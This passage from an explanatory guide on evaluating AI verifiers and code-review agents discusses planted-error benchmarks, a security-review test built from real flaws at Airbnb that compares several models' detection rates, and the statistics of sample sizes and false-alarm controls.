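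*FLAWS* compared its automatic scoring with human labels. Two people labeled each of 285 verifier outputs and disagreed on 32 of them. The automatic score matched the human label on 246 of the 253 where they agreed. The scoring rule was fairly easy to apply because an excerpt only had to point to the right passage. A verifier could therefore get credit even if it had misidentified what was wrong there.

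### Errors noticed and then left out

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) describe a reviewing system that reads a paper while keeping a log of its claims, open questions and notes, which the system updates as it finds more evidence. It then writes a review in which every strength and weakness must cite entries in the log.

Fang and colleagues tested a review system on 115 papers with planted logical errors in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The system mentioned 27% of the errors among the weaknesses in its reviews, compared with 21% for the best competing system. The researchers then read the logs for 50 missed errors of each type.

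In 44% of the missed conclusion errors, the system had recorded the inconsistency in its log but left it out of its review. In one case, it marked a claim as weak in the log because the conclusion overstated the results, but its review criticized only missing comparisons and too few experiments. The system reported 27% of the conclusion errors. If the sample is typical, it had logged about another 32% (0.44 × 73%), and reporting those too would have raised its score to about 59%.

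About half of the misses on result errors happened because the system never compared the altered number with its source table or figure. In the findings, the hardest errors to catch were reversals of cause and effect. The original and reversed claims both sounded plausible, and only the design of the experiment could show which was right.

A test that scores only the final review can't separate these failures, and they need different repairs. If the verifier never made the comparison, a checklist item that names it may help. If it noted the error and then dropped it, the team should change how it selects findings, for example by passing every serious log entry to a refuter. Reporting the whole log would recover more errors but also include every mistaken suspicion.

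### Errors from real use

A team can test a verifier on faults it has found and repaired in its own work. Suppose a customer tells the shop that a stranger received her refund, and a programmer adds the ownership check. Of the versions just before and just after the repair, only the first contains this known, natural error.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes a test built this way at Airbnb. The cases came from outside researchers who report flaws for a reward, security firms hired to attack the company's systems, and Airbnb's own engineers. Each case needed a written report and a code change that repaired the flaw. A model with access to the report then checked that the flaw was visible before the repair and gone after it. After this check, 49 cases remained.

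For 40 flaws, they also identified the change that introduced the flaw. They used a model to find the most likely change, and one of the researchers confirmed it. Flaws that took several changes to introduce were left out, such as when one change added vulnerable code behind a switch and another turned the switch on.

Three models reviewed the code with Airbnb's working instructions and no access to the reports. GPT-5.5 then judged whether a programmer who acted on the findings would have largely removed the known flaw. The table gives detection rates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

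| Model | Reviewing the change that introduced the flaw | Searching the code before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% (38–67%) | 61% (47–74%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% (20–48%) | 71% (58–82%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% (9–32%) | 37% (25–51%) |

The best model differs between the two tasks, but most of the gaps could be due to chance. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri made seven comparisons and tightened the significance threshold accordingly. Only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus on introduced changes met it.

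GPT-5.5's lead over Sonnet on that task is even less certain than the intervals suggest, partly because GPT-5.5 was also the judge. It answered "unknown" for seven of Sonnet's 40 reviews and one of its own, and the score counts "unknown" as a miss. If all seven were detections, Sonnet would have found 20 flaws, compared with GPT-5.5's 21 or 22.

The records of each run help explain the scores. On 12 of the 40 changes, Opus opened no files and reported nothing, usually because the change was small. Sonnet sometimes saw the dangerous code but described it as an unusual coding style, while GPT-5.5 worked out that anyone could use it to act on another user's behalf. When Sonnet searched the wider code but missed the known flaw, it reported an average of five other findings. In one case, it missed a flaw that exposed private messages but reported missing permission checks in five related parts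 of the same service. The researchers didn't count such findings as false alarms, since they may well be real flaws, and didn't measure false alarms at all.

Flaws from real use have no clumsy wording, and they reflect the mistakes that a particular company makes. They are also less likely than public bugs to have appeared in a model's training data. But a collection of them contains only flaws that somebody found, so a kind that everybody overlooks would never appear. Some kinds can also be overrepresented. Permission faults were so common in Airbnb's records that the researchers had to adjust their share of the sample. Planted errors can supply the kinds of flaw that the records lack, so a good test uses both and reports the results separately.

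The researchers also had a model improve the instructions after reading reports on the flaws each reviewer had missed. GPT-5.5's detection rate on introduced changes rose from 53% to 58%, a gain of two flaws. Even a larger gain would have been hard to interpret, because they tested the new instructions on the same cases. A team should choose its instructions using one set of artifacts and test them on another set it hasn't used. All copies of the same artifact belong in the same set.

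### Runs and costs

Results can vary a lot between runs. In Song's larger experiment, Claude's best run matched almost twice as many planted errors as its worst. A team should report the average and the range, since the best run alone makes any design look better than it is.

The test should also compare designs using equal amounts of computation. A checklist with a separate call for each item may use twenty times as much computation as a single adversarial prompt. In that case, the fair comparison is with the adversarial prompt run twenty times, with the findings pooled and the false alarms counted.

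Fang and colleagues made a comparison like this for review quality, though not for planted errors. They allowed every system about 135,000 tokens per paper. AgentReview used only about 20,000 per review, so they ran it six times and kept its best score, 0.50 out of 1. ProReviewer ran once and scored 0.57. AgentReview used a much larger model, so the same number of tokens didn't cost the same. Keeping the best of six reviews also favours AgentReview, since a user wouldn't know which review was best.

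### How many errors and controls?

If a verifier finds a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the 95% interval for its true detection rate is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 60 errors out of 100, this gives 60% ± 9.6 points, or about 50% to 70%.

If a verifier's false rejection rate is *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarms on *n* sound controls is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 100 controls and a rate of 3%, that chance is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so a perfect record on 100 controls is still compatible with a rate of about 3%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the rate after a perfect record is approximately 3/*n*.

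| Number of errors, or of controls | Interval when the verifier finds 60% | Highest plausible rate after no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39–81% | 14% |
| 50 | 46–74% | 6% |
| 100 | 50–70% | 3% |
| 400 | 55–65% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 57–63% | 0.3% |

If one artifact in a hundred is faulty, a verifier that catches 60% of faulty artifacts and wrongly rejects 3% of sound ones will reject about five sound artifacts for every faulty one it catches.

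The first row matters when results are reported by error class. Dividing a hundred errors among five classes leaves 20 in each, which is enough to show that a design misses nearly all omissions, but not enough to rank two designs that find 50% and 65% of omissions. If the budget is small, it's better to test three important classes with enough errors in each than to spread the errors across eight.

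Now suppose a rival finds 65 of the same 100 errors, compared with the first verifier's 60. The evidence for which is better comes from the errors that only one of them found. If the first found 10 that the rival missed and the rival found 15 that the first missed, the difference could easily be chance. Even if the rival found all 60 of the first verifier's errors plus five more, two equally good verifiers would split five such errors that unevenly about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

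Showing that one verifier catches 65% of errors and another catches 60% would take about 1,500 errors per verifier if each were tested on a separate set. If both were tested on the same set and got different results on a quarter of the errors, about 800 would be enough. Running each verifier five times on 100 errors gives a better estimate for those 100, but it isn't equivalent to testing 500 different errors.

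Errors in the same artifact may also provide less information than independent ones, because a long or confusing artifact can hide all of them. If each artifact has *m* errors whose outcomes have correlation *ρ*, *n* errors carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. A hundred errors spread over 20 artifacts, with a correlation of 0.2, are equivalent to about 56 independent errors, which widens the interval around 60% to 47–73%. Spreading the same number of errors over more artifacts narrows it.

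The result applies only to the version of the verifier the team tested. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri point out that they used general names for their models, so a provider could change a model's behaviour without changing its name. A team should record the exact version where it can, and repeat the test whenever the model, the instruction or the kind of work changes.
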